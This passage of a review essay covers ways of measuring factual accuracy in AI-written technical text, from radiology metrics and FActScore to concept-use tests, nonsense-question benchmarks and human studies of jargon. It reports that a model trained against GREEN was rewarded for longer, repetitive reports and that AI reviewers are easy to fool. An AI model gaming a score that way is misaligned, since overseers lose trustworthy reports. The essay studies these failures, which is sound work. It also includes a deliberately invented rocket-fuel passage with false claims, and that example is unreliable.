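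In a harder test, Yang and colleagues altered 2,448 real reports in stages. One stage made every abnormal finding normal, and the last reversed every finding. BLEU-1, another word-matching score, rated the fully reversed report above the all-normal one in 65% of cases, because reversal brought back disease words that the original also used. GREEN scored a faithful rewrite above one with a single abnormality removed only 54% of the time, compared with 95% for RadSEM. The test favours RadSEM because it splits reports into single findings, much as the researchers did when altering them.

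General measures of text similarity have the same weakness. *Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found that fluent, well-structured spine reports can score highly despite serious diagnostic errors. A report that puts a slipped disc at the wrong level of the spine may share nearly all its words with the correct one.

The newer measures count errors. GREEN's formula is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors),

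so a draft with eight matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.8. *GREEN* (2024) reports that its error counts had a correlation of 0.79 with radiologists' own counts, and that it tracked radiologists better than RadGraph did.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) also rates how much each error matters. The software pairs "moderate pulmonary oedema" with "no pulmonary oedema" because both concern the same condition, and records one urgent error. If a doctor ordered the scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs and the draft never mentions clots, RadMatch records a critical error, even though the draft says nothing false about them. The researchers used it to test 13 models that write reports from CT scans, and most made a larger number of significant errors than a fixed template describing a healthy patient. The models reported more unsupported findings than correct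 ones.

At least one automatic judge can now handle simple negation. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), a model called Jev got all 22 direct negations right in a small constructed test. But it wrongly marked the double negative "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion" as contradicting a report of that effusion.

### Claims one at a time

Radiology scoring can compare a draft with a report on the same scan. Most technical writing has no such reference text, so claim measures compare each statement with a body of knowledge. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern by splitting a text into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that a checker can mark true or false by themselves. They found that this mattered because a sentence from ChatGPT held 4.4 such claims on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported claims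 with unsupported ones. For a response y with a set of claims A_y, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A_y that the source supports) / |A_y|,

where |A_y| is the number of claims. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts it answers.

Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, as expected under the frequency theory. These figures are out of date, but the method is still in use.

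The formula gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong birthday lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. It also measures whether a chosen source supports each claim, which is close to measuring whether the claim is true but not the same. When the researchers examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims, they found that annotators had mislabelled three and that Wikipedia was inconsistent on another. A model can also raise its score by saying less. ChatGPT declined to answer for 14.2% of the people, and the score leaves those cases out. If they counted as zero, its score would be 50%.

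Wei and colleagues addressed the last problem in 2024 with the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which *HalluLens* (2025) describes. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into claims and check them with Google searches. Its score, F1@K, combines precision with a form of recall that rewards the model for giving enough facts. If S claims are supported and N are not,

P = S/(S + N)

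R_K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2P·R_K/(P + R_K),

and the score is zero if S is zero. K is the number of supported facts that a reader is assumed to want. An answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.8. With K at 64, recall is 0.625 and the score is 0.70. With K at 178, the same answer scores 0.35.

The choice of K can change a result more than the choice of model. *HalluLens* gives older scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64 because its answers contained fewer facts. A high K favours long answers, which is a doubtful aim for technical writing because a reader may need only one correct formula, such as the rocket equation.

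Both methods are still current. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analyzes benchmarks covering 84 models released up to 2026. The benchmarks include FActScore, with 500 test items, and two versions of LongFact, SAFE's question set, with 1,140 items each.

Software packages provide a cleaner test of recent models. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name, so a program can check whether a package recommended by a model exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models with about 40,000 responses each. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a 2024 study, had the same 3.6% rate. The best result therefore did not improve in two years, although the newer group included small, cheap models and left out the strongest ones available.

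GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned but the lowest rate per response, 2.2%. It refused 31.5% of the requests, and a refusal contains no invented packages. Because the rate per response also reflects how often the model gives no answer, someone about to install a package needs the rate per package mentioned.

### Perfect terms and bad advice

This invented passage recommends a rocket fuel:

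> Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen are cryogenic propellants, while kerosene is liquid at room temperature. Liquid oxygen boils at −153 °C. In large engines, turbopumps feed the propellants to the combustion chamber, and a nozzle accelerates the hot gas. Thrust rises with the flow of propellant. Specific impulse is exhaust velocity divided by standard gravity, and hydrogen gives a higher specific impulse than kerosene. Liquid hydrogen is also denser than kerosene. A stage with little room for tanks should therefore burn hydrogen.

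The passage has 12 technical terms, from "liquid hydrogen" to "stage", and uses all of them as an engineer would. Before the recommendation, it makes ten atomic claims, of which eight are true. One of the false claims is about the boiling point of liquid oxygen, which is −183 °C, but nothing else in the passage depends on it. The other is about density. A cubic metre of kerosene weighs about 810 kg and one of liquid hydrogen about 71 kg, so hydrogen needs far bigger tanks and the recommendation is backwards.

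The term score is 100% and the claim score is 80%, so the average is 90%, which suggests a good passage with a few slips. A claim checker may skip the last sentence because a recommendation is open to debate, and FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim.

Small edits change the claim score without making the advice any better:

| Version of the passage | Terms right | Claims true | Does the advice follow from the text? |
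|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 12 of 12 | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Boiling point corrected | 12 of 12 | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Density corrected | 12 of 12 | 9 of 10 | No |
| Ten true claims added, with no new terms | 12 of 12 | 18 of 20 | Yes |

The last three versions all score 90% for claims. Correcting the density at least gives a careful reader a chance to notice that the advice no longer fits. Correcting the boiling point removes an error that might have led an expert to doubt the rest. Padding the passage with true statements about hydrogen raises the score as much as correcting an error does.

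A coherence score would not help either, since the advice does follow from what the passage states. It would be more useful to check whether the claims that support the advice are true. Here only the density claim supports it, and that claim is false. RadMatch comes closest to this check because it ranks findings by what a doctor would do about them, but its ranking depends on medical guidelines, and most subjects have no equivalent.

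### Whether the conclusion follows

The simplest automatic check on an argument looks for contradictions. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) instructs a language model that scores radiology reports to treat internal contradictions as the most serious kind of error, above mistakes that distort a clinical decision. For example, a report might describe a structure after stating that it is absent. This check needs no outside source, but it can only find statements that conflict. It would miss the flaw in the argument that ion engines suit launches because of their high specific impulse, since that argument doesn't contradict itself.

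A stronger check is whether one text implies another, a relation computational linguists call entailment. Corbière and colleagues describe an earlier radiology measure, RadFact, that splits two reports into individual findings and tests whether each finding follows from the other report. The same test could check whether an argument's premises imply its conclusion.

It is hard to decide how much background knowledge the test should be allowed to use. Technical writers leave out premises that their readers already know, so a strict test would reject many sound arguments. A lenient test, in which the model fills in missing premises, would accept "therefore ion engines do not suit launches" even if the text never mentions that ion engines have low thrust. A human expert faces the same choice, but can ask the writer what the missing premise was.

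Most attempts to score reasoning leave this choice to an *AI judge*, a language model that grades text, usually against a list of criteria. The judge that marked down GPT-5.2's Mach-number proof caught a wrong starting theory that an entailment test would have missed. But the judge's knowledge of the subject limits how reliable its verdict is. Formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, avoids this weakness but works only for arguments that someone has translated into a formal language.

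### Twenty steps at 97%

Long arguments can fail even when nearly every step is right. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and each is correct with a probability of 97%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. The claim score would be about 97%, but the conclusion would lack support nearly half the time. With 100 steps, the chance of getting every step right falls to about 5%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 20 steps right, the model would need to get each one right about 99.7% of the time.

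Steps are rarely independent. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, partly because errors propagate. A model that gets a person's profession wrong may then invent a career to match. In a derivation, a wrong sign in step 3 can make every later line wrong. A model that misunderstands the subject will also make several related mistakes.

When errors cluster like this, more derivations are error-free at the same average accuracy. If 3% of 20-step derivations are wrong at every step and the rest have no errors, 97% are sound. If no derivation contains more than one error, the same 3% error rate per step puts an error in 60% of derivations and leaves 40% sound. An average accuracy of 97% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 40% to 97% of derivations being sound, with 54% being the figure for independent errors.

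The calculation also assumes that nobody checks the work and that every step is necessary. A model that tests its result against a known case can repair a bad step, and a conclusion supported by two separate lines of reasoning can still hold if one of them contains an error. Researchers therefore cannot use a per-claim score to work out how often a model's arguments are sound, and have to measure that on whole arguments.

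### AI models as reviewers

Reviewing a scientific paper requires all of these checks at once, and journals and authors increasingly consider using language models for it. In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya (2026) reported for *Science News* that such reviewers are easy to deceive, but also noted that human peer review is itself in crisis.

AI judges that perform well on honest text can also fail when a writer or a training process is optimising for a high score. Corbière and colleagues cite a project that used GREEN as a training reward and ended up rewarding reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition. This happened without anyone trying to deceive the judge, because the training favoured whatever raised the score. To avoid a similar problem, Liao and Melero accepted an edit to a translation only if it raised the CometKiwi score without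 lowering term accuracy.

Results are more encouraging on ordinary papers. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 24 papers about whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. The models filled in a 77-item questionnaire about each paper's methods, evidence and reliability, and three specialists answered the questions that needed expert knowledge. The researchers then checked whether adding each model's answers to the specialists' answers lowered agreement within the group. Adding answers from GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did not. Two Gemini models were more lenient and often judged that papers met criteria for causation when the experts thought they did not.

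This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the experts often disagreed. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect. The researchers considered that measure misleading with so few raters and designed their own. Whichever measure is used, a model can agree with the experts as much as they agree with each other and still be wrong about the paper.

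The models had the most persistent trouble judging a study's methods and finding contradictions within a full paper. These tasks matter most for catching fluent nonsense, since a paper can use every term correctly and still have flawed methods or contradict itself. The researchers could not directly compare the models' error rate on these tasks with the experts', so people may find them just as hard.

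Human reviewers miss errors. To test RadMatch, Corbière and colleagues had a language model plant up to seven serious errors in each of 300 radiology reports, and two radiologists compared every report with the original. On average, the radiologists listed 70% to 84% as many errors as the model had planted, even though their lists could include errors that weren't planted deliberately. They rated 29% of the errors they found as clinically significant, so part of the gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

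An automatic judge that makes mistakes can still help a reader if the two miss different errors. When radiologists audited RadMatch's decisions on 60 cases, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, so a reader who followed up its warnings would waste little time on false alarms. But RadMatch has the original report to compare with. An AI reviewer of a new paper has no correct version and must rely on its own knowledge instead.

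## Controlled tests of whether models can use the terms they define

A model with perfect term accuracy may still be unable to apply its terms to a new case. The most direct test is to ask the model to define a concept and then apply it.

### From definitions to use

Examiners can test people's understanding of a concept with a few questions. If a student defines a haiku as a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables, the examiner doesn't also ask for a hundred haikus, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a set of questions a *keystone* if only someone who understands the concept would answer them correctly.

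Their definition starts with X, the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each text that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of texts for which

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

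This guarantee covers only the interpretations in F_h. If a model's interpretation is one that no person would hold, it could agree with f* on every text in S and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin's sham villages. An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

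The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to classify examples of it, generate a new example under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. For instance, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they did not.

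Mancoridis and colleagues report overall failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is easy to misread. A coin toss would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The models actually misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. Averaging the seven models' results in each field, with the doubling removed, gives these error rates:

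| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were fairly good at recognising examples but bad at constructing them. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the examples but failed 63% of the generation tasks. For psychological biases, the models were better at writing examples than at recognising them. Writing a story about someone who won't abandon a bad investment is easy, but deciding whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion. The correct answer for each post was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

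### A model that marks its own answer wrong

When a model's use of a term doesn't match its definition, the misunderstanding may be consistent or inconsistent. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own text in a separate query and asked whether it was an example of the concept. GPT-4o's responses conflicted about 32% of the time. The rate was about 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason step by step, and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

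A further test needed no human markers. If a model answered a benchmark question correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. One model correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone at a family reunion tells you that their father's grandfather and your mother's grandfather were brothers. The model answered that you would be third cousins. This is correct because the children of two brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. But the model then graded its answer as incorrect.

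The models also had to insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since the method overlooks wrong answers that the model approves. But the rate can also be too high, because if a model tries to insert an error but leaves the answer correct, then rightly accepts it, the test counts a failure. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its own examples but failed this test about 33% of the time, so the two tests probably measure different things.

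### Whether people would pass

The study had no human control group. Its central claim is that no person would give the models' combination of right and wrong answers, but its evidence is a set of examples that the researchers chose because people would not make such mistakes. The ABAB example is convincing, but other tasks are much harder. One asked for a three-by-three game in which every payoff is different and a set number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. Many economics students who can define Pareto optimality would need several attempts to construct such a game.

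Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition may be too weak to serve as a keystone, since nobody would say a student understands the quadratic formula before seeing them apply it. They therefore repeated the analysis with keystones that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on ten further questions. This answers the objection that the keystone was too easy, but it doesn't show how people would have done on the same ten questions.

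The formal definition also treats each model as having one fixed interpretation of a concept, but a model may get the same item right on one try and wrong on the next. Under the definition, a single error counts as a misunderstanding, although a person who miscounts the syllables in one haiku still knows what a haiku is.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. In mathematics, at least, the strongest systems have clearly overtaken them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. Lean rejects any proof that uses a term inconsistently with its definition, so a model that could define its terms but not apply them could not complete one. Literary techniques and psychological biases have no such checker, and success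 in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in those areas.

### Finding an error among correct terms

A reader of technical writing has a different task, noticing when someone else has misused a concept. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tests this with answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. A language model altered well-rated answers by reversing a statement or replacing one term with another, such as "your DNA" with "your RNA". People then checked whether each altered answer was coherent and false, and rejected more than 40% of the alterations in the final batch. The test contains 1,001 pairs of original and altered answers.

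The models had no source to check against, unlike in claim-level scoring. When asked whether a single answer contained an error, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time and Gemma-3-27B, the best model, was right 71% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 60% when it saw the original and altered answers side by side. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing answers is harder than judging one at a time. Their F1 scores support this for all but one model, though Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose from 65% to 71% when it could compare.

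GPT-4o had even more trouble locating the error. When a term had been replaced, it marked roughly the right words in 47% of the answers. Even when the researchers showed it which words were wrong, it restored the original term only 28% of the time, though this score counts correct synonyms as failures.

Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 wrong attempts to locate a replaced term. In 61% of them, the words the model marked had nothing to do with the error. They call this the salient distractor problem and say that models focus on prominent scientific terms instead of checking the passage's claims. Their breakdown only partly supports this explanation. Technical terms made up 12.5% of the wrong attempts and named entities 8.8%, while generic phrases made up 35.1%. The models did mark the wrong places, since 90.6% of the attempts did not overlap the error at all, but a model that was guessing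 would also mark many generic phrases.

Larger models did little better on this measure, with an unrelated share of 61% for a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 67% for models with 1 billion. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help either, and lowered Gemma-3-27B's F1 score for detecting errors from 0.71 to 0.64. Wang and colleagues take these results as a warning against using language models to judge scientific accuracy. The warning is fair for the models they tested, GPT-4o and open models of its time, but it doesn't carry over to current AI judges, because developers have trained them much more heavily to reason and results for older models can't show how reliable they are.

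### When the sentence pattern supplies the answer

A model may also give a correct answer for a bad reason. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Where is Paris located?" and it answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps "Paris" and the sequence of parts of speech but replaces the other words with random ones. If questions about places often follow that sequence in the training text, a model can learn to associate the sequence itself with geography.

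To test this, Shaib and colleagues took three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 and trained them further on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The researchers worded the sentences neutrally, so that the verb would give no hint of the subject. They then measured how often the models still gave the stock answer after various changes. These are the results for the versions of OLMo-2 that follow instructions:

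| Change to the question | Stock answer given |
|---|---|
| None | 92–94% |
| Synonyms | 91–93% |
| Opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" | 90–93% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 13–24% |
| New sentence pattern, same meaning | 53–84% |
| Pattern belonging to another subject | 40–51% |

Reversing the meaning made almost no difference, but moving a fact into another subject's sentence pattern cut accuracy by about half. The second result is more important because a model that answered "France" only because it associates Paris with France would have done so in any pattern. The Paris question with random words does not represent the overall results well, because the models usually failed to give the stock answer to such questions.

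The training was artificial, since real writing about a subject uses many sentence patterns. Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in finished models. When they put synonyms into instructions for judging the mood of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% on instructions in familiar patterns and 36% on those in unfamiliar ones. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know what OpenAI trained it on. They instead counted an instruction as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. This weakens the comparison, because an instruction that had already led to a wrong answer was likely to do so again with a synonym in it, whatever the reason for the first failure.

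Shaib and colleagues did not test models trained to reason step by step, but current models still make a related mistake. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected from 18 recent models, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after someone has changed its key condition.

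### Questions that deserve no answer

BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, contains 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real terms but ask for something that doesn't exist. Three AI judges decide whether a model rejects the question, expresses some doubt but goes along with it, or answers as if it made sense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions.

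How well the models rejected nonsense depended more on the developer than on the size of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 78%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. DeepSeek V3.2, which has more parameters than Qwen 3.5, scored 13%. GPT-4o, the model behind many of the older findings in this area, scored 12%. All of these models now have successors, but they are recent enough to show that the problem outlasted GPT-4o at some companies and that others had largely solved it.

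More reasoning did not reliably improve scores, and it lowered them in several model families. Arena suggests that training a model to reason teaches it to solve whatever problem it receives, so it uses the extra reasoning to build an answer. This fits the earlier account of how rewards encourage guessing. Rewarding correct final answers gives a model no practice at rejecting questions unless the developer includes some that it should reject.

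Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the benchmark rewards refusing to engage more than noticing the nonsense. One question relied on the invented notion of "fiduciary intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system on the definition. All three judges gave the reply zero, though it seems to fit Arena's own description of the middle category. A lawyer would find the opening remark enough of a warning, but a reader without legal training might well skip it and use the scoring system.

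The test also doesn't penalize models for rejecting sensible questions. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. A better version would mix in strange-sounding but sensible questions, which are common in technical fields. The judges are a smaller concern. They agree about 80% of the time, but one of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the top score.

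### An impossible neutron star

In a similar test, Collins and colleagues asked several chatbots to write a journal article about a new detection by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. The prompt described a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together. No detector could have observed this, because a neutron star heavier than about 2.5 solar masses would collapse into a black hole. Only one or two of the chatbots pointed this out.

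None of them noticed the other problem, which is that the waves would be too low in frequency for LIGO. An object circling a non-spinning black hole of mass M emits its highest steady frequency in the last stable orbit, where

f = c³/(6√6 πGM).

Here c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. For 1,000 solar masses, f is about 4.4 hertz, and LIGO can detect very little below about 10 hertz. As with the rocket equation, a reader can find the error with one line of arithmetic, but only if they think to do it.

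Collins and colleagues attribute the failures to the chatbots' lack of experience among specialists, in line with the theory of interactional expertise. This may explain the replies to another of their questions, about an unusual type of wave. Some chatbots made suggestions that overlooked basic facts about the observatory, such as that nobody can turn a detector several kilometres long. But the mass limit for neutron stars is in astronomy textbooks, so a chatbot that misses it probably had the knowledge but didn't use it, because the prompt asked for an article rather than an opinion on whether the event was possible.

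Collins and colleagues call their work a demonstration and do not say which chatbots they used or how many. Their work shows that several chatbots would write up an impossible result on request, but it gives no failure rate. A chatbot could also have taken the request as a writing exercise, though a good assistant would at least have mentioned that the result was impossible.

### The same model with different sources

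In their main test, Collins and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-5.1 with two versions of the same model configured to treat ten fringe papers as authoritative. One version dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure the constant but have no accepted theory that predicts it.

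Two physicists wrote 11 questions and marked the full answers out of ten for correctness. Ordinary GPT-5.1 received between 6 and 10, and the fringe versions received between 0 and 2. One question asked whether the fine-structure constant can be expressed in terms of the Madelung constant, which describes the electrical energy of crystals. Ordinary GPT-5.1's answer, that there is no known relationship, received 7 and 8. The fringe version's answer, that an exact formula exists, received 0 from both markers.

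The fringe answers were as fluent and detailed as a specialist's. They mentioned lattices, quantization and relativistic corrections, and gave equations and references to named researchers. Their marks fell sharply while the style stayed the same, which is the study's clearest evidence that a model's manner and accuracy can vary separately. The study did not score term accuracy, and some of the fringe terms would puzzle a physicist. It also does not show how often models produce such answers unprompted, because the fringe versions were following instructions.

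The two physicists co-authored the paper and chose the fringe papers, so they were not neutral markers. This is unlikely to have changed the result, because the scores were so far apart and the physics is well established. The other authors say they could not have told the good answers from the bad without the physicists' help. They did not test outside readers.

Ordinary GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, also answered basic questions about two specialised subjects, and experts mostly rated its answers 7 or higher. This fits Collins's expectation that models will usually repeat the mainstream view.

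### Right once and right every time

Most of these tests report how often a model is right on one try. Kelly and colleagues measured how often it stays right when someone repeats the question or changes the details. They used 544 elementary tasks, such as counting objects in a picture, reordering a string of letters or following a simple rule. The tasks are grouped into 136 families, and the four tasks in each family share a logic but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 current models attempted every task six times.

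If a model gets c of n attempts right, the chance that k attempts picked at random from them are all right is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right on five attempts out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, since only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts leave out the wrong one. The strictest score requires four correct attempts at all four tasks in a family, 16 in total.

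| Model | One try | Four tries at one task | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on one try but 29 points apart on the strictest score. Much of this difference arises because small differences on each task compound over the four tasks in a family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on those four tasks were independent, its score would be 0.938^4, or about 77%, close to its actual score of 80.5%. So a model that fails one task is only slightly more likely to fail a similar one. That is hard to explain by a missing concept, which should affect the whole family. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall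 came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts and half from tasks that it sometimes got right.

These figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. They are also a poor guide to technical writing as a whole, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% on the tasks that involve calculation or following exact rules. On simple written tasks, the best models therefore now rarely state a rule and then fail to follow it, as GPT-4o did with the rhyme scheme. Small models still do this fairly often. In 42 cases, most or all of them from small, fast models, the model worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one.

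More reasoning helped greatly here, unlike on BullshitBench. On the calculation and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strictest measure rose from 55.1% with little reasoning to 97.5% with a lot. Extra reasoning catches mistakes in carrying out a task, but a model may still never consider whether the task makes sense.

People made mistakes too. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. On the 315 candidate questions that the researchers gave to volunteers or staff, a single person working without tools was right 80.3% of the time. This rose to 90.8% after the researchers removed the questions that people found hardest or that proved ambiguous, which is still below the best models' accuracy on one try. Each person attempted a question only once, so nobody knows how people would score on the stricter measures. The result makes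 it doubtful that people who can define a concept would have passed all of the potemkin tests.

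## Experiments on readers who cannot check the content

A fluent error does harm only when a reader accepts it. Long before language models existed, psychologists tested how people judge material they cannot check. They wrote or altered the material themselves, so they could change its form without changing its argument, which is hard to do with AI text.

### A meaningless equation in an abstract

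Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people in his new fields were too impressed by mathematics. He recruited 200 Americans with a master's degree or doctorate through an online labour market and asked them to rate the research in two real abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about the job prospects of people with a criminal record. For each reader, one abstract, chosen at random, included an extra sentence that gave the equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract. For each abstract, the 100 readers who saw it without the extra sentence served as a control, which the Sokal hoax lacked.

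The table gives the average rating of the abstract with the equation minus the rating of the one without.

| Field of degree | Readers | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall effect was small, a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. It was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

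Readers with scientific or mathematical degrees didn't rate the abstract higher or lower because of the equation. They may have recognised it as nonsense and judged the research on its merits, or they may have skipped it. Eriksson also points out that he compared readers by degree, not mathematical skill, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

It was reasonable for these readers to be impressed, because someone who cannot read an equation can still infer that a team with a mathematical model has probably done more work than a team without one. That guess is usually fair and fails only when somebody adds an equation for show.

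### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran a similar test with brain science, which Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe and repeat in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. Participants read about a psychological finding, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and then rated an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a reason (people have trouble taking another person's point of view), while bad ones restated the finding (people make more mistakes when judging what others know). Half the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the reasoning.

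The 2008 study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. Taking a class in the subject was evidently not enough to prevent this effect in the students, though 22 is a small sample.

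A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, cited by Väth and colleagues, found that this effect was mild but highly significant among laypeople. It was stronger for text than for pictures of brains, and stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was.

Väth and colleagues ran their own version online with 430 people, from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Including neuroscience in the explanations raised ratings most among people with the least expertise. In their fitted model, this effect was near zero for people with a natural-science degree and negative for people with a doctorate in neuroscience. But expertise did not clearly help people tell good explanations from bad ones, and even some experts gave high ratings to a restatement of the finding. The study fell well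 short of its target of 1,000 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from expertise.

In the classroom study, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the same finding on a scale from −2 to 2 between 2008 and 2022. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, the opposite of the usual effect, and the bad explanation scored close to zero either way. The same item showed a similar pattern in the online study. Ratings differed more between some items than between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with one or two texts may mostly measure the effects of those particular texts.

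*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), by Weisberg and two colleagues, tested whether the extra sentence of neuroscience makes an explanation more satisfying only because it makes it longer. Length and neuroscience raised satisfaction independently. A plain mention of the brain raised it as much as technical jargon did, so readers were responding to the subject as well as the vocabulary.

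### The Dr. Fox lecture

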